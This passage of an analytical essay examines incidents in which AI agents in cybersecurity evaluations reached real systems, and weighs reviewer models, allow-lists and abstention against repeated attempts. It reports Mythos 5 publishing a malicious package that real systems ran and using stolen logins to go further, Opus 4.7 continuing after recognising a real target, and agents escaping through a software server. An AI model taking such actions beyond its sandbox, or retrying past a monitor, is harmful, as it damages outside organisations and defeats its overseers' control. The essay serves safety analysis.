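Constantin (2026) concludes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the failures at the four labs were largely a problem with one supplier, rather than four companies losing control of their models. The models' behaviour still mattered. Google says its model stopped in all three cases, but only after gaining access. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs after its reasoning identified the target as real.

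The evidence for a single cause comes mainly from the contractor, Irregular, which traces the issue to a single test scenario. Anthropic, however, describes a different scenario for each of its three incidents. A critic quoted by The Record said of Irregular's account that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Accidental internet access could still be the common cause even if the scenarios differed.

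If it was, one check could have prevented many of the failures. Before each test, the contractor could confirm that the environment has no open connection and that no real organisation uses the fictional names. This is the same fix as adding a known shared cause to the list of failure events. Irregular says it now wants to check names before every run, because new websites appear all the time.

### Actions that no redraw can undo

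Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public website. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, and the model treated the website as part of the exercise. The website's security system removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to reach more of the company's systems.

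Discarding that run and starting a new one would not have reversed any of this. In the most serious of the three incidents, four runs reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Starting over would not have undone that either, because the company can change its passwords but can't make copied records secret again.

Redrawing after an action takes effect can increase the harm. Suppose an agent sends a customer's invoice to the wrong person with probability 0.05. If it sends one message and stops, the average number of misdirected invoices is 0.05. If it keeps sending invoices until one reaches the right person, the average is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. If a checker catches each mistake before the message goes out, the average is zero.

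In these incidents, the checks came much too late. Anthropic's earliest incident was in April, but the company did not begin the review that found it until July 23. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

Some agents' work can wait for a check. An agent that repairs a program can edit a copy of the code. If the tests fail, the system can discard the copy and start again, and it replaces the real code only once they pass. This meets the premise about waiting as long as the agent can't affect anything outside the copy. That isolation can fail, however: Anthropic and Irregular didn't know that their test environment was open, and OpenAI's agents got out through the server that supplied their software.

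Some actions need review before the end of a run, so a checker can review each one before it happens. OpenAI offers customers a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need special permissions, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on records from the attack on Hugging Face, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

Catching most dangerous actions may not be enough if the agent keeps trying. If the reviewer catches each dangerous action with 95% probability, independently of the others, an agent that makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. If the system ends the run at the first rejected action, the chance falls to 5%. For dangerous actions, abstention is therefore much safer than asking the agent for another attempt.

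The reviewer may also share the agent's mistake. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet connection were real, but then concluded that the environment was a simulation. A reviewer with the same false information could easily have approved the action. A fixed rule that allows connections only to listed addresses doesn't depend on what either model has read.

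A reviewer that treats every attack as suspicious would not work well in these tests, because the task is to attack a simulated target. Irregular says that existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate actions. Even a checker that wrongly flagged only 1% of actions would raise three false alarms in a simulation with 300 actions. If there were one real incident in every 10,000 simulations, that would be about 30,000 false alarms per incident.

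### Agents in tests and in use

OpenAI and Anthropic ran these tests without some of the safeguards in their released products, to measure what the models could do. The failure rates may therefore be much higher than in real use. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often agents break into systems outside their task. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the agents ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's released products. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents.

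These are the developers' own claims about failures they had already studied. The previous section's bound for changed inputs doesn't apply, because the system itself has changed. The developers would have to measure the rate again with the safeguards on, using agents that have real internet access and are told so in their prompts.

Rare failures would matter at a large scale. If an agent caused an irreversible failure once in 10,000 runs and the safeguards made these failures 100 times rarer, a service with 10 million runs a day would still have about ten a day.
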